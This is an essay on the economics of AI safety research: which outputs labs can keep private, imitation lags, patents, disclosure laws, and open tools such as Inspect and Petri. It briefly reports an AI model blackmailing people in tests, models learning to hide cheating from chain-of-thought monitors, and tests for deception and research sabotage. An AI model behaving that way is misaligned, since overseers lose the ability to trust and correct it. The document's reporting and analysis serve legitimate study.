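# Which AI safety research outputs can be kept private, and what that means for free-riding

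## What makes a piece of safety research a public, club or private good?

AI safety research aims to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. Universities, charities and government institutes do some of it. Much of the rest happens inside labs, the companies that build the most capable models and compete with one another for customers. The research may produce a paper that explains a training method, a free testing tool, a small model that screens a larger model's answers, or a team that has learned what tends to go wrong. Competitors can get some of these outputs for free but are unlikely to get others at all.

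Whether a piece of safety research is a public, club or private good affects who pays for it. A lab that expects its rivals to use whatever it invents has less reason to invent it, and the rivals have less reason to do the work themselves. Economists call it free-riding when someone uses what others paid for and contributes less than they would if they had to make or buy it themselves. The economic categories apply to particular goods rather than to a whole field, so each output of safety research has to be classified separately. People often say that AI safety is a public good and that labs will therefore free-ride on one another, which may well be right for some of these outputs.

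### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for everyone else, as with bread, and non-rival if it doesn't, as with the light of a street lamp. Excludability is the degree to which the holder of a good can stop others from using it, from not at all to completely. A good can have either property without the other. An uncrowded bridge is excludable because its owner can put up a toll gate, but it is non-rival because one more car doesn't get in the way of the others. The nectar in an orchard is rival, since bees can use it up, but the owner cannot keep the neighbours' bees away from it.

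The economist Paul Samuelson gave non-rivalry its mathematical form in 1954. For an ordinary good, the total X is the sum of what individuals consume:

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

For a collective consumption good, as he called it, each individual's consumption equals the total:

xᵢ = X for every individual i

If a lab publishes a method and nine others read the paper, all ten have the whole method. An improvement to it is therefore worth making if the total that all ten labs would pay for it exceeds the cost of making it, whereas another loaf of bread is worth baking only if the person who eats it values it at more than it costs to bake.

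Those formulas do not include exclusion, but Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, credit Samuelson with both properties. Desmarais-Tremblay studied the letters and drafts of the period in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, and credits the exclusion property to Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance who worked it out over about thirty years. This account looks better supported. Musgrave had already made the free-riding argument in a 1939 footnote: when many people pay for a service, one person who pays less hardly changes the supply and provokes no reprisal, but if everybody reasons this way, the service shrinks. (The argument assumes many payers, and the leading AI labs are few enough to notice when one of them contributes less.) In a 1959 footnote he added that joint enjoyment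 is not enough to make a good public, since a whole audience enjoys the same circus and the circus can still sell tickets. He combined the two properties into one definition in a 1966 paper, published in 1969, and the familiar two-by-two table appeared in his 1973 textbook with Peggy Musgrave.

According to Cole and McGinnis, James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom separated out common-pool resources in 1977. The table below gives one everyday example and one from AI safety for each of the four cells.

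| | Holder can exclude others | Nobody can practicably exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: a loaf of bread; an hour of computing time for safety experiments | Common-pool resource: fish in the open ocean; a public set of test questions, which loses its worth as developers train on it |
| Non-rival | Club good: an uncrowded toll bridge; a safety training method that a lab has not published | Public good: street lighting; a published paper that explains such a method |

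The table classes the test questions as common-pool because they become less useful for measurement with use, even though anyone can copy the file without loss. Once models have trained on the questions, a good score no longer shows much. The table uses "common-pool" broadly, for anything open to all that use can deplete. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a textbook unit, reserves the term for resources that a community shares but closes to outsiders, and calls those open to everyone "open-access".

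Computing time, in the private cell, is an input to safety research, and it is hard to find a finished piece of research that belongs there. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) lists computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent as both rival and excludable, and these are all inputs too. Outputs are seldom rival, because copying a paper, a dataset or a trained model leaves the original intact. Expert help comes closest to an exception, since a person who spends the week with one team cannot spend it with another. Whether a safety output is a public or a club good therefore depends mostly on whether people can be excluded from using it.

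Samuelson thought excludability was the less important property because exclusion is often wrong even where it is possible. If one more listener costs a broadcaster nothing, a charge that drives the listener away destroys a benefit and saves no resources. Similarly, a lab that keeps a working safety method private does not have more of the method as a result, and its rivals do without. Musgrave resisted Samuelson's view for most of the 1960s before accepting it. His earlier argument was about revenue, since nobody pays for what they can have anyway. Exclusion therefore helps get a method paid for, but it also keeps the method from people who could use it at no extra cost.

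Rivalry and excludability are both matters of degree, and excludability changes with law, governance and technology (Saylor Academy, *Public Goods and Bads, Open Access, and Shared Resources*). *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) describes how economists have more often treated both as fixed features of the good. Treating them as fixed is misleading for research outputs, because the same reward model is a club good while it sits on a company server and becomes a public good if somebody posts the file.

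Musgrave's 1969 paper also has a way of writing down the cases in between. Take two neighbours, A and B, who each treat the water of the same stream. Let Y_A and Y_B be what each contributes and X_A be A's private consumption. A's welfare is then

U_A = U(X_A, Y_A + γY_B)

where γ is the strength with which B's effort reaches A. At γ = 1 the neighbour's work is as good as one's own, and at γ = 0 it is worth nothing. A similar number serves for labs. The spillover share, written θ, is the fraction of one lab's safety output that each rival can use without paying. A published paper with working code may have a θ close to 1, and a method that never leaves the building has a θ close to 0.

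### Why a secret method is not a private good

An unpublished method is private in the ordinary sense, but it isn't a private good in the economic sense. *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer's 1990 paper on economic growth, gives the reason. It describes technology as "a non-rival, partially excludable good", which makes it neither a conventional good nor a public one.

The argument behind this runs as follows. Let F(A, X) be what a firm can produce with a stock of designs A and a quantity X of rival inputs such as machines and labour. To double its output the firm can build a second identical factory. It needs twice the machines and twice the labour, but it can use the old designs again:

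F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

If the firm doubled the designs as well, output would more than double. Economists call this a nonconvexity. Suppose now that every firm takes prices as given and pays each rival input what its last unit adds to output. With the production function above, those payments come to exactly F:

X · ∂F/∂X = F(A, X)

That leaves nothing to pay whoever came up with A. A firm will spend money on designs only if it can sell above cost for a while, which requires keeping at least some others from using them. Romer therefore concluded that price-taking competition cannot last in such an economy and that firms with some monopoly power take its place. Even then, too little human capital goes into research in the model. The companion article, *Are Nonconvexities Important For Understanding Growth?* (1990), argues that private parties supply most technical advances because the benefits,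 unlike those of public goods, are at least partly excludable.

A secret safety method fits this description. It is non-rival, since a second lab could run it tomorrow and the first would still have all of it. It is excludable for as long as the secret holds. That makes it a club good whose club happens to have one member. (The theory of clubs deals with how many members there should be and what they should pay.)

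A safety method is non-rival even though the lab that developed it may lose customers when a competitor uses it too. That loss can be large, but it comes from a smaller competitive edge, the commercial gain from having safer or more reliable models than competitors. The method itself works as well as before. If lost profit counted as rivalry, every invention whose owner faces competition would be a rival good, and the distinction between rival and non-rival goods would be useless.

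To share a private good, the owner must give some of it up. A lab that lends out a thousand processors, for example, has a thousand fewer to use. A lab can share a secret with one partner, five or everyone and still use it. But sharing a secret is hard to reverse, because the lab can't make a rival's engineers forget what they learned, whereas it can ask for its processors back.

### The research and the risk it lowers

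The goods discussed so far are research outputs, such as methods, tools and trained models. People usually care about an outcome, a lower chance of catastrophe. Outputs and outcomes are different goods with different excludability, and a lot of imprecise talk about AI safety as a public good comes from confusing them.

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish a core good from the tools that help to supply it. In health, the core good is a set of conditions that support human health, and the tools include medical knowledge and early-warning systems. In one of their versions for AI, the core good is safe and controllable AI systems, and the tools include safety assessment frameworks and verification protocols. They write that such tools "may themselves be excludable or rivalrous" even where the final benefit is neither. They also show that others have applied the term "public good" to different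 things. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice applied it to safety protocols and verification mechanisms, the Manhattan Declaration on scientific understanding of AI to scientific knowledge, and a working report with Chinese authors to the capacity to govern. Blomquist and colleagues' distinction would make most of these tools, and somebody could withhold at least the protocols, verification mechanisms and scientific knowledge.

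The lower catastrophic risk that safety research aims for, by contrast, is about as pure a public good as one can find, in the sense that nobody can be excluded from it. CORE Econ suggests testing whether a harm is a public bad, one that affects everyone, by asking whether people can be protected from it. A polio epidemic was a public bad until the vaccine arrived, after which a person could be protected separately from their neighbours. If an AI system that nobody can control did damage on a world scale, no lab could protect only its own customers, and people who had paid for safety research would be no safer than people who had not.

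Everyday harms are less evenly spread. If a bank's chatbot gives customers false information, the bank suffers, and a lab that sells it a more reliable model protects that bank but not others. Some of the protection that safety research provides is therefore excludable. It looks much like ordinary product quality, and a lab can charge for it.

The two levels also differ in whose effort counts. In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, Grace (2016) used economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods by what their supply depends on. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one capable country can protect everyone, whereas eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because one country that fails can reinfect the rest. Grace placed solving the technical problems of making a very powerful AI system safe, taken in isolation, in the same category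 as deflecting an asteroid, and reasoned that some government would probably make a serious attempt if there were no race. Grace was considering a future in which governments lead AI development, so the analysis did not cover companies' incentives.

This seems right about discovery, since somebody only has to find the method once. But it leaves out a step needed for protection. Deflecting an asteroid spares even people who know nothing about rockets, while a safety method only protects against the systems whose developers use it. Blomquist and colleagues describe the weakest-link version, in which unsafe development in any one place could create risks for everybody. Excludability connects discovery to protection, because a lab that finds the method and keeps it private makes its own models safer but remains exposed to everyone else's. The lab therefore has a selfish reason to give the method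 away, which it has to weigh against the competitive edge it would lose.

The Blomquist paper claims that the safety and capabilities knowledge from safety research often has "clear public good characteristics". Separating the research output from its outcome lets us test this claim, which holds up on non-rivalry but is weaker on non-excludability. The paper gives two reasons for thinking the knowledge is non-excludable. One is that safety measures, once in place, protect people well beyond the organisation that created them. This is true of the outcome, but it doesn't show whether a rival can obtain the measure itself.

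Their other reason does concern knowledge. They write that advances in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) or in robustness may face temporary restrictions through intellectual property, but eventually influence practice across a field where open preprints and open-source releases have been the norm. That norm reflects what researchers have chosen to do, however, and a lab with a commercial reason to stop publishing can stop. "Temporary" could also mean a month or five years, and if labs replace their leading models every few months, a year of exclusion may outlast the product it was meant to protect.

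The claim also covers capabilities knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to make models more powerful, and here it seems too strong. If that knowledge were clearly non-excludable, no lab could hold a technical lead for long by keeping quiet, and labs would hardly bother to try. Other passages in the same paper also count against the claim. It says major AI powers will probably resist sharing safety advances that seem to carry strategic advantage. It lists areas where safety work is closely tied to capability, including technical alignment research (work on getting models to pursue what their developers intend), reliability improvements and methods for overseeing systems at scale. It describes incident-response protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content as easier to separate from capability. Labs would probably guard the first group more closely. Its research agenda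 leaves open whether patents and trade secrets make the benefits of testing frameworks and robustness measures excludable.

The claim seems to hold for the outcome and for published safety knowledge. For unpublished knowledge, it is a prediction that exclusion will not last, and whether that is right probably depends on the kind of output.

### What labs produce and how they keep it

Five kinds of output cover most of the field.

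- Ideas and papers are findings and methods that someone can write down, such as a recipe for training a model to refuse dangerous requests.
- Open tools and datasets are the software and collections of examples that researchers release so that others can test or train models with them.
- Reward models and safety classifiers are trained models in their own right; a reward model scores another model's answers in order to steer its training, and a safety classifier reads prompts or answers and flags those that break a policy.
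- Tacit know-how is skill that people have and use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down, for instance a feel for when a training run is going wrong.
- Safety-tuned weights are the numerical parameters of a model after training meant to make it behave safely, and whoever holds them can run the model.

A lab can keep a research output from rivals through secrecy, law or technical control of access. Secrecy means the lab doesn't publish, limits which staff know, and hopes nobody else works it out. Legal tools include patents, copyright, trade-secret claims, licence terms and employment contracts. Technical control typically means keeping a model on the lab's own servers, so that customers can send it questions and get answers without having a copy of the model file.

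These protections fail in different ways. Secrecy can end suddenly, when somebody talks or a similar paper comes out elsewhere. A patent binds even a rival who made the same invention independently, but the lab must disclose the method to get one. To enforce it, the lab must find out what happens inside a competitor's training process, which is hard for an outsider. Keeping a model on a server protects its weights, but a rival can still study its answers or use them for distillation, which means training another model on those answers so that it behaves similarly.

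Labs combine these protections. A lab may keep a safety classifier on a server, forbid copying in the licence terms, and never describe the training data. It is then more useful to ask whom these protections together can exclude, and for how long, than simply whether the classifier is excludable.

### Three yardsticks

Excludability is a matter of degree, and most of it can be measured with three quantities. The imitation lag is the time between one lab having an output and a rival having an equivalent. The relative cost of imitation is what the rival spends to get that equivalent, divided by what the original cost. The number of users is how many parties are able to use the output. A pure public good would have a lag and a cost ratio of nearly zero, and anyone who wanted to use it could. An output under perfect exclusion would have one user indefinitely.

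Most real cases are mixed, and the same research can be classified differently depending on the measure. For example, a paper might fully describe a safety training method that takes an enormous amount of computing to run. Everyone has the idea on the day of publication, so its lag is zero, but perhaps only four or five organisations can afford to use it. Someone who looked only at the lag would call the method a public good, while someone who counted users would call it a club good with a small club. Both would be partly right, because the idea is public but the computing time needed to use it is private.

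In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured the cost and time of imitating 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% of the time. In about half of the cases, though, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%, and in about one in seven the imitator saved nothing. Patents did little to stop imitation, as rivals had imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

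An average cost ratio of 65% means that the typical imitator avoided roughly a third of the original cost, which would correspond very loosely to a θ of 0.35. But Mansfield and his colleagues counted the whole expense of bringing a product to market, including plant and start-up costs, and a rival has to pay for a factory even if the idea is free. Software doesn't need a factory, so copying an open tool may cost a tiny fraction of what the original did. For a safety method that requires a large training run, the ratio may be closer to the one Mansfield found in industry.

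For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield asked 100 American firms in 13 industries how soon their rivals learned of their plans and inventions. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had the details of how it worked within about a year of its development. They would still need time to make their own version, so these periods are best treated as the first part of an imitation lag.

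Two later surveys covered which protections firms trusted. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Richard Levin, Alvin Klevorick and colleagues at Yale surveyed about 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, who rated each means of protection from 1 to 7. Being first scored well, at 5.4 for products and 5.1 for production processes. Patents scored 4.3 for products and only 3.5 for processes. Secrecy scored higher for processes (4.3) than for products (3.6), probably because a buyer can take a product apart, while a process stays inside the factory.

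*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, reports a larger survey of the same kind, covering 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing in 1994. Managers now judged secrecy effective for about half of both product and process innovations, and patents effective for about a third of product innovations and under a quarter of process innovations. Both surveys are limited because they record managers' opinions rather than observed copying, but both found that patents protect processes less well than secrecy does.

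The contrast between products and processes may be the most useful point here for AI safety. A method for training a model to behave well is a process. Customers see the finished model but not its training, so secrecy probably protects the method fairly well and patents probably protect it badly. A classifier that a lab releases as a file is a product, and anyone who downloads it can inspect it. The analogy is limited because researchers at chemical firms in the 1980s did not expect to publish their work, and engineers there could not copy a plant as easily as someone can copy a file.

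None of the four studies covers AI, and the same survey may not have been run on AI safety methods. Without one, the measures have to come from individual cases: how long after one lab described a method another had it working, what the replication cost, and how many groups succeeded. These cases overrepresent methods that spread, because when a lab successfully keeps a method private, there is no replication to record.

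## Can a safety idea be kept from rivals once it is known to work?

Of the five kinds of output, a written idea is the hardest to keep from rivals once published, because the lab can't take it back from people who have read it. The lab therefore has to decide before publishing whether to keep the idea private. After publication, only a patent could stop rivals from using it, and the lab would have to plan for that in advance too.

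### Arrow's disclosure problem

A lab that keeps an idea secret will also find the idea hard to sell. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, wrote that the value of information to a buyer "is not known until he has the information". Suppose a lab has a training method that halves the rate at which a model gives dangerous answers, and offers it to a competitor for a fee. The competitor can't tell what the method is worth until the lab explains how it works, but after that the competitor has the method and no longer needs to pay.

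Arrow thought that buyers might base their offers on what similar information had usually been worth. They would then offer too little for an unusually good method, and its owner would probably keep it. Selling is also risky, because the first buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and pass it on. The problem would disappear if the seller kept enforceable rights over the idea after explaining it, but Arrow doubted that any law could fully protect something so intangible.

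AI labs can partly get around this by letting a competitor test the finished model without explaining how they trained it. Testing works best for common faults, such as refusing harmless questions, which a few thousand prompts will reveal, and less well for rare and dangerous behaviour. Even a buyer who knew every detail of a method for preventing such behaviour might not know how much it helps.

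The owner of an idea can also profit by using it, but Arrow pointed out that others may be able to exploit it better. This is usually true of university groups and charities that work on AI safety, because they have no leading model to improve. They also have no easy way to sell a method, so they lose little by publishing it. A large lab has more to gain from secrecy because the method would improve its own product.

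### What rivals learn from the news alone

Arrow also described how an idea can leak without anyone revealing its details. Suppose elaborate tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Another inventor hears of the result and starts testing chemically related metals. That inventor is using the discovery, and it would be very hard to make them pay for it.

The same applies to safety methods. A rival that is considering a research project will compare its cost, C, with the value of success, V, multiplied by the chance of success, p. The project is worth doing if

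pV > C

Say the project costs $10 million, success would be worth $40 million, and the rival puts the chance of success at 10%. The expected value is $4 million, so the rival doesn't start. Then another lab announces that the approach works. If the rival now puts the chance at 80%, the expected value is $32 million and the project is clearly worthwhile. (These figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them much.)

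The news also shortens a rival's search. If there are 20 possible approaches, each costing $1 million to try, and only one works, a lab that tries them in random order will need 10.5 attempts on average. If the announcement narrows the list to four, a rival will need 2.5, or about 24% of the original search cost. By the loose conversion applied earlier to Mansfield's figures, that would be a spillover share θ of about 0.76, even though the rival hasn't seen any details of the method. This assumes that the rival believes the announcement. Companies have reasons to exaggerate how safe their models are, so a bare claim is less convincing than a result that outsiders can check.

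### Learning from human preferences

The best-known alignment method began as a joint publication by researchers at two competitors, OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward. A good backflip, for instance, is hard to define in numbers but easy to recognise.

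Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The system acts, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the reward that a second network predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The second network, now usually called a reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

The link between choices and rewards is a formula. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, then the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

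P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, this gives 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make these percentages match the recorded choices as closely as possible. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues cited earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, some of it from 2011 or earlier, and described their contribution as making the basic approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. Much of what other labs learned from the paper was therefore that a known idea worked at scale.

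By the end of 2022 the method had become standard for chatbots. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues called it "widely used" for making AI systems more helpful, honest and harmless, and cited papers from that year by OpenAI, DeepMind and their own employer, Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The imitation lag depends on where one starts counting. OpenAI and DeepMind had the idea at the same time, so there was no lag between them. OpenAI itself took about five years to get the method from simulated robots to the assistants of 2022, so that period doesn't measure how long rivals needed to copy it. The three labs' papers on assistants all appeared within a single year, which suggests a lag of less than twelve months for the version that mattered commercially.

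This history is weaker evidence about the effect of publication than it may seem. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, also co-wrote the Constitutional AI paper. Anthropic would have known about the method even if nobody had published it. The method also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. A safety method without that commercial benefit might spread more slowly, even if a paper explained it fully.

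### Constitutional AI

In December 2022 Anthropic published a two-stage training method that replaces some of the human feedback with feedback from an AI model. The model applies a short list of written principles, which the researchers called a constitution.

In the first stage, the researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it prompts that invite harmful replies. They ask it to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from the list, then rewrite the answer. They can repeat this several times with different principles. They then train a fresh model on the final rewritten answers.

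In the second stage, that new model produces two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI model picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices, mixed with human judgements about helpfulness, train a reward model. The reward model then guides further training, as in the 2017 method.

Bai and colleagues reported that human raters found a model trained with Constitutional AI less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback about harm. They also noted that ordinary training on human feedback uses at least tens of thousands of human labels, which often remain private. A rival that reads about that method still has to collect its own labels. Constitutional AI needed only about ten principles to cover harmlessness, and Anthropic put principles and example prompts online with the paper. Publication therefore gave rivals a larger share of what they needed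 to use the method and left them less to pay for.

One rival, the Chinese lab DeepSeek, documented that it used the method. It wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) that it had employed "the constitutional AI approach", and cited Anthropic's paper, which had come out 24 months earlier. The actual lag before adoption was probably shorter, since a lab can use a method for some time before describing it, and DeepSeek was founded only in 2023.

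Some of those 24 months may also have gone on waiting for a good enough model. The method relies on an AI judge, and Bai and colleagues found that larger models were much better at spotting harmful answers. DeepSeek used its own model as the judge, with several votes on each question. On a standard test of such judging, the model scored 89.6 with six votes, slightly above the 88.7 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without voting. A lab without a model of that quality could have read the paper in 2022 and still got much less out of it. (Making a published method work also takes skill that papers leave out, which is a separate obstacle.)

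Anthropic designed the method to make a model harmless, but DeepSeek seems to have wanted it for something else. DeepSeek described it as a source of feedback for open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer, and reported large gains in "subjective evaluations". That passage doesn't mention harmful requests. A rival can use a technique for a purpose other than the original one, so the paper's spillover share could be high even though the reduction in risk is small.

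### A finding from 2025

An equally clear case is harder to find among safety methods first published in 2025 or 2026. The nearest may be a finding about chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In March 2025 OpenAI described using one model to read another's chain of thought and flag signs of cheating. It also warned against penalizing a model during training for thoughts that look bad, because the model may keep cheating but stop writing about it.

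In July 2025, about four months after OpenAI's paper, researchers from several competing labs publicly endorsed this kind of monitoring in a joint paper about preserving it. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, treated chain-of-thought monitoring as one of the dominant approaches, though its panel questioned the approach on the grounds that "detection is not prevention".

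A joint paper shows that researchers at rival labs accepted the finding, but not that their employers changed how they train models. Still, this kind of advice is about as hard to keep private as a safety output can be, because it fits in one sentence and a rival needs no data or code to follow it.

The list of documented cases may also be short because labs now say less about how they train their models. A company that copies a method doesn't have to say so, and DeepSeek's acknowledgement was voluntary. Other companies' silence is therefore weak evidence that they don't use the method.

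### Delay, partial publication and silence

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, notes that a company can win a larger share of the market if it patents an innovation or keeps it secret. Companies that come later can free-ride on the leader's research, and the paper cites studies in which the advantages of coming later often outweighed those of being first. A lab that expects this has a commercial reason to delay its followers by holding ideas back.

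In 2023, Google's researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had had the chance to build the findings into its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which drew on the Washington Post. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter rules at Google DeepMind, including a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication, as summarised in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

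These articles all rest on the same investigation, so they don't confirm one another. They also leave unclear how much alignment research the embargo covers. It reportedly applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI, and a method that makes a chatbot more reliable could easily count as strategic.

A six-month embargo is short compared with the 24 months that passed before DeepSeek reported using Constitutional AI, but it adds to the time a rival needs after publication. If a competitor can get a published method working in three months, the embargo triples its lag to nine. A lab has a fair chance of keeping a secret for six months, since the rivals in Mansfield's 1985 survey usually took about a year to get the details of an invention.

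A lab can also publish a result without explaining how to reproduce it. The DeepSeek report, for example, names the constitutional approach, but the passage doesn't list the principles DeepSeek used. Model cards, the documents that describe how a company built and tested a model, often leave out such details too, and they can come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The lawmakers' complaint concerned Google's promise at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, which did not include a promise to share training methods.

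Some results are never published. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which also relied on the Financial Times, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Publishing a competitor's weaknesses would embarrass it but also help it fix them, so it isn't obvious whether publishing would be in a company's commercial interest.

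The fullest account of labs not publishing their safety research is a 2025 forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, which collects statements from current and former lab staff. They disagree about how much OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the research relevant to catastrophic risk is published, but that colleagues might meet more resistance to publishing. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met such resistance on several projects. Two Anthropic researchers said teams there are fairly free to publish and weigh the value of a paper against the effort of writing it. One of them had said in 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt the company commercially, though it did not publish everything.

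The post's author is confident that labs keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why. The author suspects commercial motives, such as gaining a reputation as the only safe lab or a head start if regulation tightens. Other possible explanations are innocent, including that good papers take a lot of time to write, that small engineering improvements don't seem worth a paper, and that some findings would help people misuse models or make models more powerful.

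Bad publicity can also discourage companies from publishing. One reader of the original version, *On closed door safety research*, recalled that Anthropic got hostile press coverage after it reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, while companies that published no such findings avoided it. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the author that it was much harder to publish research on a problem without offering a solution. If that is common, companies are most likely to keep warnings private, even though rivals could use them with almost no effort.

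Not publishing an idea may also hold back distant labs more than nearby ones. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", and thought this would help labs in the same area but probably not those in China. For a lab like DeepSeek, the published paper may have been the main way to get the idea.

The trend towards less openness seems to have continued. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity AI, was urging academics to publish more openly because leading AI companies were releasing less of their research.

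### What patents can do

In principle, only a patent could let a lab publish an idea and still stop rivals from using it. A patent would also solve Arrow's problem, because the lab could explain the method to a buyer without losing its rights. Large technology companies file patents on machine-learning techniques, but it is unclear how many of these cover alignment methods, and no lab is publicly known to have enforced one against a rival.

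There are good reasons to expect little enforcement. A patent requires something new, and the 2017 paper cites years of earlier work on the same basic idea. An inventor who publishes before filing also generally loses the right to a patent in Europe, though American law allows a year's grace. The patent office normally publishes the application, including the disclosure that a patent requires, 18 months after filing.

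Another weakness of patents is their limited scope. Arrow noted the "enormous difficulties" of separating one item of information from others that resemble it. A patent on having a model criticise and then rewrite its answers might not cover having a model score several answers and keep the best, though both methods could serve the same purpose. Patents are also territorial, so an American one would generally not cover training that DeepSeek carries out in China.

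Outsiders can rarely see how a competitor trains its models, so the easiest way to prove infringement would be to cite a statement like DeepSeek's, in which the rival names the method and its source. If labs started suing over alignment methods, their competitors would presumably stop publishing such statements, and everyone would know less about which safety methods are in use.

### What the law makes labs publish

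Disclosure laws could force developers to reveal their ideas, but those in force in 2026 mostly don't cover methods. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, which could include the details of a training method.

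The European Union's AI Act goes further, but the extra detail is for the regulator rather than the public. Since August 2025 it has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. They must also keep technical documentation that covers training techniques and, for the most capable models, alignment and fine-tuning. The regulator can request this documentation but must protect any trade secrets in it, so competitors don't see it.

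Companies seem to be responding to such rules. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were publishing or updating their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". A rival might learn from a framework that a lab screens its model's answers for help with biological weapons, and from a risk report how well the screening did in tests. The rival would still have to work out how to build the screening, but it would know, without running its own experiments, that another lab had succeeded.

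## Are open safety tools and datasets free for everyone to use?

A lab that reads about a rival's safety method still has to build its own version, but if the rival releases a finished tool or dataset, anyone can download it in minutes. The spillover share is therefore usually close to 1 for the files themselves. But somebody has to maintain the files, tests can lose their value as people use them, and running a free tool on a leading model can be expensive.

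### Four examples

*Inspect* is a software framework for testing language models, made by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A test in Inspect has three parts. A dataset holds the prompts and target answers. A solver sends each prompt to the model and can add steps, such as asking the model to criticise its own answer. A scorer then grades the result by comparing text or using another model.

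The British government pays for Inspect and made it public in May 2024. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute counted more than 50 contributors, including frontier labs and other countries' safety institutes. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, provides ready-made tests. Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that maintains it, said in September 2025 that the collection had more than 90 tests and that its users included the institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the research groups METR and RAND.

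Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 to automate a different kind of test. The user writes a short instruction, called a seed, that describes a situation. An "auditor" model then plays out the situation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. In the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models and found several kinds of misbehaviour.

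Anthropic has since used Petri on every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 on, and the UK institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic had also used it in a collaboration with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that, as IT Brief reported, already hosted Inspect.

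Anthropic also released HH-RLHF, one of the best-known open safety datasets, in 2022. It contains roughly 170,000 pairs of conversations, and in each pair a person marked the more helpful or less harmful one. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model.

TransformerLens is a free library for interpretability research. Researchers can use it to run a model, record the numbers at each layer, and change them to see how that affects the output. Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, started the project, and outside contributors have helped extend it.

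### Public by choice

All four are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. A competitor can build any of them into a closed product without paying the maker.

The makers of open safety tools and datasets could have kept them private. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said she had "cleared" Inspect for release, according to Computing's *UK AI Safety Institute releases 'Inspect' toolset to evaluate AI models*. She could presumably have refused. Anthropic still has auditing tools that it uses internally, and its *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a new component whose design resembles that of those tools.

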